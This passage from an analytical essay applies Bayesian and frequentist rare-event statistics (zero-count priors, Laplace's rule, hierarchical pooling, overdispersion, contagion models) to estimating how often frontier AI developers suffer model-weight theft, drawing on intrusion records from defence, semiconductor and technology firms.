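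The 1/λ prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, such as 0.01 to 0.1 or 0.001 to 0.01. An advantage is that switching from years to months doesn't change it. But there are infinitely many such ranges near zero, and a clean record can't rule any of them out, so their combined weight is infinite and the posterior can't add up to 1. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, rejects the prior for zero counts for this reason. Setting a minimum rate fixes this, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen. The posterior mean for the developers is 0.015 thefts per firm-year if the minimum is one theft per thousand firm-years, and 0.005 if it is one per million.

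Statisticians disagree about which default prior is best. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, partly because it agrees with the rule of three, while Semkow ranks it last of the three that work for zero counts. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, a review for physicists, cites an argument that the choice makes little difference to the upper bound if the prior reflects the "positive attitude of rational scientists". Physicists build a detector because they think it has a fair chance of detecting something, so they should not put nearly all their prior belief on rates too low to detect. The five developers' four years were not designed as an experiment, however, so someone could reasonably believe that thefts happen once in 500 firm-years. For that person, a bound of 0.15 per firm-year would be far too high.

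*The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) traces how Jeffreys moved away from the idea that one prior uniquely represents ignorance and came to think of priors as conventions. The 4.8% and 2.4% in the table seem best treated the same way. Each comes from applying a conventional prior to 20 firm-years with no known thefts, and the record gives no basis for choosing between them.

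### When a cautious number enters a decision

The choice of convention can decide whether a security measure gets funded. Suppose that the $20 million-a-year measure in the earlier example would stop half of all thefts, each of which would cost $1 billion. At the uniform prior's average rate of 0.05, it would prevent $25 million of losses a year, which justifies buying it, but at the Jeffreys rate of 0.025 it would prevent only $12.5 million, less than its cost. An official who used the rule-of-three bound would value it at $75 million a year and might buy more measures like it.

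Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that both upper bounds and default priors mislead decision-makers. Their main example began when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders. They needed the test's false-positive rate to find the chance that she was ill, but the test had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives.

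The rule of three gave a false-positive rate of at most 3 in 13,000. Combined with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, this upper bound put the child's chance of illness after a positive result at about 2%. The bound was meant to be cautious, but a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result easier to dismiss, so using it increased the risk of missing a real illness. With a prior based on medical experts' knowledge of the test, the average false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000 and the chance of illness was 5.3%.

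Assuming a high theft rate can have the same perverse effect. Suppose a government is deciding whether a four-year-old model is still secret enough to be worth guarding. At 0.15 thefts per firm-year, the chance that nobody has stolen it is 55%. At 0.025, it is 90%. An official who adopts the higher rate to be cautious may conclude that the model has probably been stolen, or soon will be, and spend less on protecting it.

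Winkler and colleagues also object that default priors contain beliefs no one holds. The standard ones for a probability give even odds that it exceeds 50%. For an AI developer's annual risk of theft, this means assuming, before seeing any data, that a typical developer is as likely as not to have its model weights stolen in most years. Few people would accept that if asked directly, and with so little data the assumption affects the answer.

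Their alternative is to express what is already known as a prior. In one example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction, while the old agent caused one in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. They assumed that the new agent would on average be as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance of being less than five times as risky. After the 167 patients without a serious reaction, the upper end of their estimate was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. When they varied the strength of the prior from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, the upper end never exceeded 0.4%.

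Stolen model weights have no obvious predecessor on which to base a prior, as the contrast agent did. An analyst who thinks thefts are rare might choose Gamma(1, 50), equivalent to one theft in 50 firm-years. After the developers' clean record, this gives an average rate of 0.014 thefts per firm-year and a 1.4% chance of theft in the next year. Another analyst, who thinks foreign intelligence services are more capable, might choose Gamma(2, 10), equivalent to two thefts in ten firm-years. With the same record, the average rate is 0.067 and the chance of theft is 6.3%. Both analysts are candid about their beliefs, as Winkler and colleagues recommend, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than four. Records from other industries and structured interviews with experts, which later sections discuss, may narrow that gap.

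### Why engineers keep default priors

Reliability engineers have practical reasons to prefer default priors. Atwood, writing for the US nuclear regulator, noted that people with various agendas will challenge a risk assessment, and a prior that follows a published rule is easier to defend than one based on somebody's opinion. A developer estimating its own theft rate for a regulator is in a similar position, because it would benefit from a low estimate and outsiders would have good reason to distrust a prior that its staff had picked.

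But Atwood also showed that a default prior can produce nonsense. For an emergency cooling system in nuclear power plants, pooled data from seven years gave a 5.8% chance of failure when needed. When Atwood used the Jeffreys prior to estimate the chance for each year separately, every year came out worse than the seven-year average. The Jeffreys prior for a probability has a mean of 50%, and each year had few trials, so the prior pulled every yearly estimate towards 50%.

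The remedy was a compromise called the constrained noninformative prior. The analyst chooses the prior's average, and a formal rule makes the prior as vague as possible otherwise. For a Poisson rate with a chosen average of λ₀, the result is Gamma(0.5, 1/(2λ₀)). If an analyst sets the average at 0.02 thefts per firm-year, the prior is equivalent to observing half a theft in 25 firm-years. Updating it with the developers' record gives Gamma(0.5, 45), with an average rate of 0.011 and a 95% upper bound of 0.043. With a chosen average of 0.2, the posterior average is 0.022. The tenfold difference between the prior averages shrinks to a twofold difference between the posterior averages, which helps when analysts have only a rough idea of the rate.

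However, the prior always includes half an imaginary theft, so the average it gives after a clean record can never exceed the Jeffreys figure of 0.025. Someone with good grounds to believe that theft is common can't express that belief with this prior. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, compare it with other methods and reserve it for cases where the outside information is generic or available only in summary form. They prefer to use data from similar equipment where such data exist.

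Semkow proposes another default prior, based on the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits a stated constraint. Here the constraint is an average rate of one event per observation period. For 20 firm-years without a known theft, this gives a Gamma(1, 20) prior and a Gamma(1, 40) posterior. The posterior has a mean of 0.025 thefts per firm-year and a 95% upper bound of 0.075, half the bound given by the rule of three.

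That lower bound comes from in effect counting the clean period twice, not from additional evidence, because the prior takes its 20 firm-years from the length of the record itself. The answer also depends on whether the analyst updates in stages or all at once, which it should not. If the developers went another 20 firm-years without a theft, updating the existing posterior would give Gamma(1, 60), but starting again with the full 40 firm-years would give Gamma(1, 80).

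Semkow defends the proposal by calculating that it has lower bias and lower expected error than the uniform prior. But the calculation uses the observed count in place of the true rate. When the count is zero, it measures how far each estimate lies from zero, so the lowest estimate always does best. For an event as damaging as the theft of a frontier model, being the lowest is a poor reason to prefer an estimate.

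### Laplace's rule and the calendar

Forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, the rule puts the chance that it will occur in the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). The formula follows from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before seeing any data. For 20 firm-years without a theft, it gives 1/22, or 4.5%, for the next firm-year.

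The choice of a firm-year as the trial is arbitrary, though, and using months instead would change the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years and want the probability of another decade without one. One treats the past decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21.

The five developers, taken together as an industry, have gone four years without a theft. The chance of at least one theft in the next four years comes out differently for each way of dividing up the time:

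| Length of one trial | Clean trials so far | Chance of a theft in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1 | 33.3% |
| One year | 4 | 44.4% |
| One month | 48 | 49.5% |
| Infinitely short | Unlimited | 50% |

Every row uses the same record with a different prior. Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of a theft in the first trial. With yearly trials, that means a 50% chance of a theft in the industry's first year. With monthly trials, it means a 50% chance in the first month and a 92% chance by the end of the first year.

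Letting the slices become infinitely short, as in the last row, fixes this. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T). If there were S events in T years, with T fixed in advance, that chance is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). The unit of time cancels out, so years and months give the same answer. For one developer in the coming year, t is 1 and T is 20, which gives a 4.8% chance of theft.

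This is the same 4.8% that the uniform prior gave, because the continuous version of Laplace's rule is the gamma–Poisson update with one imaginary theft. Sevilla and Erdil say that the imaginary event makes their formula aggressive, and that the formula gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also warn against using it to forecast a period much longer than the one observed. The continuous version stops the estimate from depending on how time is divided, but the estimate still depends on the choice of prior.

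*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually gives too high a probability for unprecedented events. In 1950, soon after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, it would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within the year. The essay proposes choosing a realistic probability for the first year, based on comparable events, and updating from there. The Gamma(1, 50) prior above roughly follows this approach, giving each developer a first-year probability of about 2%.

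### After a first theft

Suppose we now learn that an outsider copied one developer's weights during the four years. The exposure is still 20 firm-years, but the count rises from zero to one. The table shows how each estimate changes.

| Prior | Average rate, no thefts | Average rate, one theft | 95% bound, one theft | Chance of theft next year, one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.237 | 9.3% |
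| Jeffreys | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.195 | 7.1% |
| 1/λ | None | 0.050 | 0.150 | 4.8% |
| Semkow's maximum entropy | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 4.8% |
| Constrained, average 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.087 | 3.2% |
| Informative, Gamma(1, 50) | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.068 | 2.8% |
| Informative, Gamma(2, 10) | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.210 | 9.4% |

A first theft multiplies the average rate by (a + 1)/a, whatever the exposure. The estimate doubles if the prior contains one imaginary theft and triples if it contains half of one. In the contrast agent example, the prior contained 0.042 of an imaginary reaction, so a single real one among the 167 patients would have raised the estimated risk 25-fold. An analyst can check a prior before adopting it by asking how much a first confirmed theft ought to change the estimate. If one theft ought to raise it tenfold, a should be about 0.11, and all the priors in the table would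 raise it too little.

The default priors also move closer together as thefts accumulate. The uniform prior gives an average rate twice the Jeffreys figure when there are no thefts, a third higher after one, and 14% higher after three. Atwood and Vaurio conclude that even a few failures make the details of the prior matter much less. Informative priors converge more slowly if they contain many imaginary firm-years. After three thefts, the Gamma(1, 50) prior gives an average rate of 0.057, compared with 0.20 for the uniform prior.

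A prior can respond too slowly to data when the original belief was badly wrong. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, tested this using a constrained prior for a pump that was expected to fail once in every 1,000 attempts to start it. Even if the pump failed in 25 of 50 attempts, this prior would put its failure probability at only 5%, a tenth of what the Jeffreys prior gives. The constrained prior gives very high values almost no probability, so even overwhelming data can't move the estimate far enough. They compared it with priors that have heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability. One of these moderated the estimate after zero or one failure in 50 attempts, but largely followed the data from the second failure onwards.

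Another of their alternatives is a mixture of two priors, one for a pump in good condition and one for a degraded pump. A similar mixture suits a developer whose defences may be much weaker than they appear. Suppose an analyst gives 90% weight to the Gamma(1, 50) prior and 10% to Gamma(2, 10). The 20 firm-years with no known thefts reduce the weight on Gamma(2, 10) to 1.7% and give an average rate of 0.015 thefts per firm-year. If three thefts from the same period later came to light, that weight would rise to 47% and the average rate to 0.11, almost twice what the Gamma(1, 50) prior would give on its own.

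## What can be learned from defence, semiconductor and technology firms?

The two analysts with informative priors put a developer's chance of theft next year at 1.4% and 6.3%, and 20 firm-years of data are not enough to settle their disagreement. Defence, semiconductor and technology firms have been guarding secrets from foreign intelligence services for much longer than AI developers have. An analyst can ignore these firms' records, treat them as if they came from AI developers, or give them partial weight.

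Suppose, for illustration, that defence, semiconductor and technology firms suffered 15 known thefts of core secrets in 300 firm-years, a rate of 0.05 per firm-year. If we ignore these firms, the five developers' rate could be anywhere from zero to the rule-of-three bound of 0.15. If we merge everyone, the rate is 15 thefts in 320 firm-years, or 0.047, and the developers' 20 firm-years without a known theft barely affect it. A third option, partial pooling, estimates each group's rate from its own data and the other groups' data, weighted by how informative each group's data are.

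### How partial pooling works

The model has two levels. Each group has its own rate, which determines its count, and all the rates come from one common distribution:

count in group i ~ Poisson(λᵢ × Eᵢ)

λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β)

(The symbol ~ means "is drawn from".) Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The parameters α and β correspond to the imaginary thefts and firm-years in the priors above, but the analyst now estimates them from the groups instead of choosing them. The average rate across groups is α/β. For a given average, a larger α means the groups' rates are more alike.

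As before, the estimate after k events in E firm-years is

estimated rate = (α + k) / (β + E)

With α = 2 and β = 40, the average rate across groups is 0.05, and nine groups in ten have rates between about 0.009 and 0.12. For the AI developers, with no thefts in 20 firm-years, the estimate is 2/60, or 0.033 per firm-year. This is a weighted average of the developers' own rate of zero, which has weight E/(β + E), here one third, and the average across groups, which has weight two thirds. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage.

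Shrinkage is strongest where a group has little data. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, fitted the model to 23 records of lost off-site power at nuclear plants and found α = 2.1 and β = 23 years. One record had a single loss in 3.9 years and another had five losses in 21.5 years, so their own rates were similar (0.25 and 0.23 a year). The formula gives 0.12 for the short record and 0.16 for the long one. A third record, with no losses in 26 years, gets 0.043 instead of zero.

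These adjustments reduce the error on average, but they can make an individual estimate worse. If one developer's defences are much weaker than everyone else's, shrinkage will make that developer look safer than it is until enough thefts are discovered.

The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the sector or the firm as the group. Pooling the AI developers' 20 firm-years assumes that all five have the same rate. If each developer instead has its own rate drawn from Gamma(2, 40), its estimate is based on only four clean firm-years and is 2/44, or 0.045. A fuller model would have three levels, with firms varying within sectors and sectors varying around an overall average.

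### When a chip designer's record is relevant

Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular group to have a higher rate than another. The rates can still differ a great deal.

Chip designers' records can inform estimates for AI developers only if a higher-than-expected number of thefts from chip designers is a reason to raise the estimate for AI developers too. That makes sense if the same attackers pursue both and both rely on similar defences. There is some evidence that attackers cross sectors. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) reports on one such operation, and *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen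 information and spread through networks. But an intelligence service has a limited number of skilled hackers. If it moved them from chip companies to AI developers, thefts would fall in one sector as they rose in the other, and pooling data from the two sectors would give misleading estimates.

An analyst does know some differences between AI developers and the other firms in advance. A thief needs an advanced factory to make a chip from a stolen design but can run stolen model weights on rented computers, which suggests a higher rate of compromise for AI developers. On the other hand, a model may be out of date within a year, whereas a weapon design can stay useful for decades.

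A company's age could raise or lower its risk of compromise. Older companies have more outdated systems for intruders to exploit, but young AI companies have grown so fast that their security may not have kept up. An older company's longer record also includes years when attackers and defences were different.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) analysed a commercial database of cyber incidents from 2008 to 2020. Malicious data breaches were significantly more frequent at firms with many employees and at those with high revenue. Once the model allowed for size and other factors, the frequency of these breaches did not differ significantly between finance, healthcare and other industries. This is mildly encouraging for pooling data across industries, although "other industries" groups defence, chips and software together. The analysis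 also used fewer than 3% of the database's 132,126 events, because it needed company details and known financial losses, and losses are rarely published for thefts by spies.

Security spending alone is a poor guide to a company's theft risk. Spending more should prevent some thefts, but companies that face more attacks also tend to spend more, so a simple comparison could find that the biggest spenders suffer the most thefts.

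Disclosure duties also differ between sectors, which distorts any comparison of known thefts. Malavasi and colleagues found that healthcare firms had more incidents of lost or stolen data, but US healthcare firms must report breaches affecting 500 or more people, and the government publishes these reports. US defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon, which doesn't publish the reports. A low public count for defence might therefore reflect secrecy more than good security.

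### Counting the known cases

Five well-known intrusions show how hard it is to build a fair comparison. Investigators, the companies or press reports linked each to a foreign state.

| Firm | Sector | Access began | Became public | What the intruders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Technology | 2009 | January 2010 | Intellectual property |
| NXP | Semiconductors | 2017 | November 2023 | Chip designs, according to a Dutch newspaper |
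| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Technology | May 2023 | January 2024 | Staff email |
| Microsoft | Technology | November 2023 | January 2024 | Executives' email and, later, source code |
| F5 | Technology | Before August 2025 | October 2025 | Source code and details of security flaws |

F5 makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic. It learned of a breach on 9 August 2025 but delayed announcing it at the request of the US Justice Department, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) dates the announcement to 15 October, more than two months later.

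The table can't provide a rate, because it includes only firms that were broken into. Suppose 5 firms out of 50 each suffer one theft in ten years. The true rate is 5 thefts in 500 firm-years, or 0.01 per firm-year. An analyst who studied only the five victims would count 5 thefts in 50 firm-years and get 0.1, which is ten times too high.

As with the cohort of AI developers, the remedy is to fix the list of firms before looking for cases. One possible rule is to take the ten largest firms by revenue in each sector at the start of 2016, follow them for ten years, and count thefts of core secrets by state-linked intruders. This rule would exclude Google's case because it happened before 2016, F5's because the company is too small, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's because the intruders took email. It would include Microsoft's case, and NXP's if the company was among the ten largest. The analyst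 would then have to search the records of all 30 firms with equal care, including firms that never made headlines.

The famous cases cannot replace that search, and they include no defence contractor. The counts below are therefore invented to show the method.

| Sector | Firm-years | Thefts of core secrets (illustrative) | Rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Semiconductors | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
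| Technology | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| All three | 300 | 15 | 0.05 |

Even with real counts, the sectors would not be fully separate, because a theft from a technology firm could lead to one from a defence firm. The day after F5's announcement, Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025) warned that the stolen source code could help attackers exploit F5 equipment.

### Adjusting for known differences

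When the analyst knows how AI developers differ from the comparison firms, covariates can represent those differences. A covariate is a measured characteristic, such as size, that the model allows to raise or lower the rate:

log λ = log(0.05) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + u

Here x₁ and x₂ are the characteristics, b₁ and b₂ are their effects, and u is the remaining difference between groups. The groups then only need to be exchangeable after allowing for these characteristics. *Comprehensive Statistical Modeling of Cyber Risks and Analysis of Data Breaches* (Sun, 2024) uses a related model for quarterly counts of data breaches, with a negative binomial distribution, which lets counts vary more than a Poisson distribution does.

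Because the equation uses logarithms, each effect multiplies the rate. Suppose the value of model weights triples the rate of theft and a smaller staff halves it. The expected rate for AI developers becomes 0.05 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.075. If α stays at 2, β becomes 26.7, and the estimate after 20 clean firm-years is 0.043 instead of 0.033.

The factor of three would have to come from judgement, though. In this simplified picture, all AI developers have model weights to steal and none of the comparison firms do, so the data can't separate the effect of the weights from any other difference between the sectors. The effect of firm size, for example, is easier to estimate because size varies within each sector.

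A discount is more suitable when the analyst doubts that the outside data are relevant but can't say whether they make the rate look too high or too low. The analyst multiplies both the outside thefts and the outside firm-years by a weight between 0 and 1, a method called a power prior. At a weight of 0.1, 15 thefts in 300 firm-years count as 1.5 in 30. Adding the Jeffreys prior's half a theft and the developers' 20 firm-years without a theft gives 2 thefts in 50 firm-years, or 0.040 per firm-year. A weight of 1 would give 0.048, and a weight of 0 would give the earlier Jeffreys estimate of 0.025.

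The discount reduces the influence of the outside rate but leaves the rate itself at 0.05. If AI developers are three times as likely as the outside firms to suffer a theft, discounting after a clean record lowers the estimate when it should be raised.

### Three sectors say little about a fourth

How far we should trust data from the other sectors depends on how much compromise rates differ between sectors. In principle we can estimate this from the data, since very different rates imply a small α and therefore weak pooling, but three sectors are too few to do so in practice.

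The table below compares four spreads in the sectors' rates, keeping the average rate at 0.05. Spread is the standard deviation of the rates divided by their average, which equals 1/√α for a gamma distribution. The third column gives the probability of the illustrative counts of 2, 5 and 8 at each spread, relative to the first row.

| Spread between sectors | α | Relative likelihood of the counts | 95% bound for a new sector with no record | Average rate for AI developers after 20 clean firm-years |
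|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.010 |

The technology firms had four times as many thefts as the defence firms, but a model with no difference between sectors fits the counts almost as well as one with a difference (a relative likelihood of 0.97). The counts are strong evidence against only the widest spread between sectors. Across the spreads considered, the estimate for AI developers varies almost fivefold.

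The estimated rate for AI developers therefore depends heavily on the analyst's prior on the spread. From the same counts, an analyst who considers only the two smaller spreads, and thinks them equally likely, gets an average rate of 0.044, while one who considers only the two larger spreads gets 0.023.

Longer records would not solve the problem. Even if the analyst knew the three sectors' true rates exactly, they would still have only three numbers from which to estimate the spread. If the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would run from about half the observed value to more than six times it. Narrowing that interval requires more sectors, but adding banks, drug companies and law firms would bring in companies less and less like AI developers.

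*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) showed the same difficulty with data on coaching for a US college admissions test. With results from eight schools, a prior that treated every spread as equally plausible gave sensible estimates, mostly below 20 points. With the first three schools, it left substantial probability on unrealistically large spreads. With one or two groups, this prior gives an infinite spread and no pooling, whatever the data.

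Gelman's solution was a weakly informative prior, which makes absurd values unlikely without encoding everything the analyst knows. For the three schools, he used a half-Cauchy distribution, which favours small spreads but has a long tail of large ones. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) later supported the half-Cauchy as a default. By 2018 Gelman preferred a half-normal prior, which has a much shorter tail, as he explained in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*.

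The prior's tail matters for theft rates. If τ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of sector rates, then at τ = 1 the middle 95% of sectors span a fiftyfold range of rates, which already seems wide. At τ = 3, the range is more than 100,000-fold. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 gives a 20% chance that τ exceeds 3, while a half-normal with the same scale gives 0.3%. Data from three sectors can't be relied on to correct the half-Cauchy prior.

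*Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) combined even sparser data, from two medical trials of a rare disease. It compared half-normal priors with scales of 0.5 and 1.0 and recommended the wider one if very large differences between trials were possible. Reporting the theft rate under both scales would be reasonable here too.

### Empirical Bayes and the full Bayesian fit

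A common shortcut, empirical Bayes, finds the values of α and β that make the observed counts most probable and then treats them as known. For the illustrative sectors, these values are about 21 and 420. Updating on the AI developers' clean record gives an average rate of 21/440, or 0.048, with a 90% interval from 0.032 to 0.066.

That interval is far too narrow because it assumes that α is 21, and the counts give little evidence against an α of 4 or 1. A full Bayesian fit also puts a prior on the spread and averages over its possible values. If the four spreads in the table start out equally likely, the average rate for AI developers is 0.040 and the 90% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.072. The upper end hardly moves, but the lower end falls by a factor of six. The interval would be wider still if the calculation allowed for uncertainty about the overall average, which it fixes at 0.05.

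Empirical Bayes can also produce an extreme estimate. If one of the eight technology thefts had happened to a defence firm instead, the counts would be 3, 5 and 7. These vary less than chance alone would produce on average, so the best-fitting spread in the sectors' underlying rates would be exactly zero. The method would then merge all the sectors as if their rates were known to be identical.

With more groups, the shortcut is often good enough. For the 23 power-loss records, Kelly and Atwood got an average of 0.09 a year and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.20 with both methods. They also showed that a full Bayesian fit can be sensitive to the shape of the common distribution. For digital control equipment whose failure rates varied greatly between sources, a gamma distribution gave an average rate of 0.09, while a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, gave 1.1. The medians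 were much closer, at 0.011 and 0.007 respectively.

The average of 1.1 was above the distribution's 95th percentile of 0.55 because a few hypothetical sources with very high failure rates had pulled it up. Kelly and Atwood suggested that the median may represent such a population better. For theft rates, the median describes a typical sector, but a government adding up expected thefts needs the average, including the part that comes from sectors nobody has observed.

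## Do intrusions arrive independently of one another?

In May 2026 a single piece of malware reached both OpenAI and Mistral. The Poisson model would treat the two compromises as unrelated. Partial pooling lets rates differ between groups, but it still assumes that each firm is compromised independently of the others.

Under a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed. This may happen because some firms are easier or more attractive targets than others, or because one campaign or shared software flaw hits many firms at once.

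### Two explanations for the same counts

Suppose five developers suffered eight compromises, broadly defined, over four years, with two in each of four firm-years and none in the other 16. The mean is 0.4 per firm-year and the variance is 0.64, so the counts are overdispersed.

Without names and dates, the counts could have come from a single weak developer that was compromised twice every year, or from two campaigns in the same year that each hit the same four developers.

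Both histories average two compromises a year, but they lead to different forecasts. If one weak developer has a rate of two a year and the others are safe, the chance of a year with no compromises is exp(−2), or 14%. If campaigns strike in one year out of four, that chance is about 75%, but each year with a campaign has eight compromises. Improving security at one developer would prevent nearly all the compromises in the first history and only a quarter of them in the second.

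Names and dates would settle that case, but they don't help when the same firm suffers several compromises. The first may have made the others easier, for example by giving attackers passwords, or the firm may have been weak all along. In the Pólya process, a standard model of contagion, a firm with k compromises in t years has a rate of

(r + k) / (b + t)

where r and b are constants. Each compromise raises the rate, and quiet time lowers it. Earlier sections used the same formula to estimate a fixed but unknown rate from a gamma prior. There, a compromise changed only the analyst's estimate, whereas here it changes the firm's actual risk. The two models give every sequence of dates the same probability, so even a very long record of dates cannot tell them apart. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, who modelled how often people fall ill, noted that their methods could not separate the two either.

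Evidence about how each intrusion happened can help show whether one led to another. Attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, in March and October 2026. In March, TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack, got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process installed automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). In October, an unidentified attacker used a key that LiteLLM had accidentally exposed in May and failed to revoke, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The October attacker apparently needed nothing from the March intrusion, which suggests weak defences rather than contagion.

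### Counting intrusions at 41 organisations

The usual model for overdispersed counts is the negative binomial distribution. It arises when a random factor multiplies each firm's Poisson rate, and the factor follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/r. If the expected count is μ, then

variance = μ + μ²/r

P(no events) = (1 + μ/r)^(−r)

A small r means a lot of extra variation. As r grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson.

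*Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (Leslie, Harang and colleagues, 2019) compares the two distributions using data on 41 clients of a company that monitors other organisations' networks. It counts an intrusion when an analyst has confirmed that malware was active on a client's devices, even if the malware did not steal or damage anything. This definition would include the TanStack malware at OpenAI but exclude the outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos, since they needed no malware.

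Over several months, one client had 149 intrusions and others had none. To explain the differences, the researchers used each client's internet traffic, number of computers, violations of security policy, how often it appeared in Google Scholar and how closely it resembled a university. Each additional policy violation was associated with about 24% more intrusions. Research-oriented organisations had about 6.5 times as many intrusions as otherwise similar ordinary clients.

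The table compares three of their fits. The extra variation is γ, which equals 1/r. The dispersion figure should be close to 1 if a model allows for the right amount of variation, and a lower BIC (Bayesian information criterion) indicates a better fit after a penalty for complexity.

| Model | Variance when the mean is 10 | Dispersion | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 10 | 3.00 | −20.3 |
| Negative binomial, γ = 0.01 | 11 | 3.04 | −22.4 |
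| Negative binomial, γ = 1.31 | 141 | 1.01 | −56.2 |

On these measures, γ = 1.31 is clearly the best of the three. But it predicted badly for two clients with unusually high counts, so the researchers preferred γ = 0.01, which fitted those two better. That model is almost a Poisson model and was not a statistically significant improvement on the Poisson. Its log-likelihood was slightly worse, at −93.7 compared with −92.2.

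The BIC also exaggerates the advantage of γ = 1.31. Leslie and colleagues calculated the BIC from the deviance, which compares a model's fit with the best fit its distribution allows. Raising γ makes that best possible fit worse, so the deviance can fall even when the predictions have not improved.

The counts clearly vary more than a Poisson model allows, but how much more depends on the weight given to two clients. A sample of 41 is very small for a model with 14 coefficients, and the estimate for universities is based on only two clients. The researchers suspect that clients with no intrusions may follow a different distribution from the rest.

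Some of the excess variation came from measurable differences between clients. When Leslie and colleagues dropped the number of computers, the Google Scholar count and the resemblance to a university from their Poisson model, its dispersion rose from 3.0 to 6.6. The remaining excess could come from unmeasured differences or from campaigns that hit several clients. These two explanations can't be separated because the data contain only one total per client and no dates.

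### The zero-event bound with a random factor

The rule of three assumed that the five developers' clean record came from a Poisson process with one fixed rate. Suppose instead that each developer has its own random factor, which stays the same for all four years, with r = 1. The chance that one developer has no thefts in four years is 1/(1 + 4λ), so the bound for all five solves

(1 + 4λ)^(−5) = 0.05

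λ = (20^(1/5) − 1) / 4 = 0.205

The upper bound on the average rate rises from 0.15 to about 0.21 thefts per firm-year. For a developer picked at random, the corresponding annual probability rises from 14% to 17%. With r = 0.76, which corresponds to the γ of 1.31 above, the bound on the average rate would be 0.23.

A factor shared by all five developers has a much larger effect. If one factor applies to the whole record and r = 1, the chance of no thefts is 1/(1 + 20λ). Setting this to 0.05 gives 20λ = 19, so the bound on the expected number of thefts rises from 3 to 19, or 0.95 per firm-year. The bound is higher because the 20 firm-years contain only one draw of the factor, which may have been low by chance.

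| r | Separate factor for each developer | Shared factor, redrawn every year | One shared factor for all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 10 |

(All bounds are in thefts per firm-year. Without a random factor, the bound is 0.15.)

Conditions shared by all five developers weaken the bound only a little if they change every year, because four years then give four draws of those conditions. The bound becomes almost useless when shared conditions also persist. That is a realistic worry for model weights, because if a foreign intelligence service decided to make AI developers a priority, the risk to all five could rise together and stay high for years. A clean record might only mean that no service had yet made that decision.

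The 0.95 figure is a bound on the average rate over all the conditions that might have prevailed, not a forecast for next year. If the average were 0.95, a clean record would suggest that the developers had been in an unusually quiet period. The expected rate for next year would then be about 0.05 per firm-year if the quiet conditions continued, but 0.95 if the factor were drawn afresh. The record doesn't show which is more likely. It also can't be used to estimate r, because a list of zeros gives no information about how much counts vary.

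### When one intrusion leads to another

A shared factor raises or lowers everyone's risk together, but it doesn't make one compromise cause another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) makes this distinction between Cox processes, in which the rate of events varies at random, and Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events.

Some of the intrusions affecting AI developers were probably linked. The tampered version of LiteLLM in March 2026 led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to several developers, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). That breach apparently helped the outsiders who found Mythos in April. Mistral, a victim of the campaign, also became a route to new victims in May. For about three hours, a tampered version of its Python package collected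 credentials from Linux machines that loaded it, according to Mistral AI.

In the simplest Hawkes model, the rate at time t is

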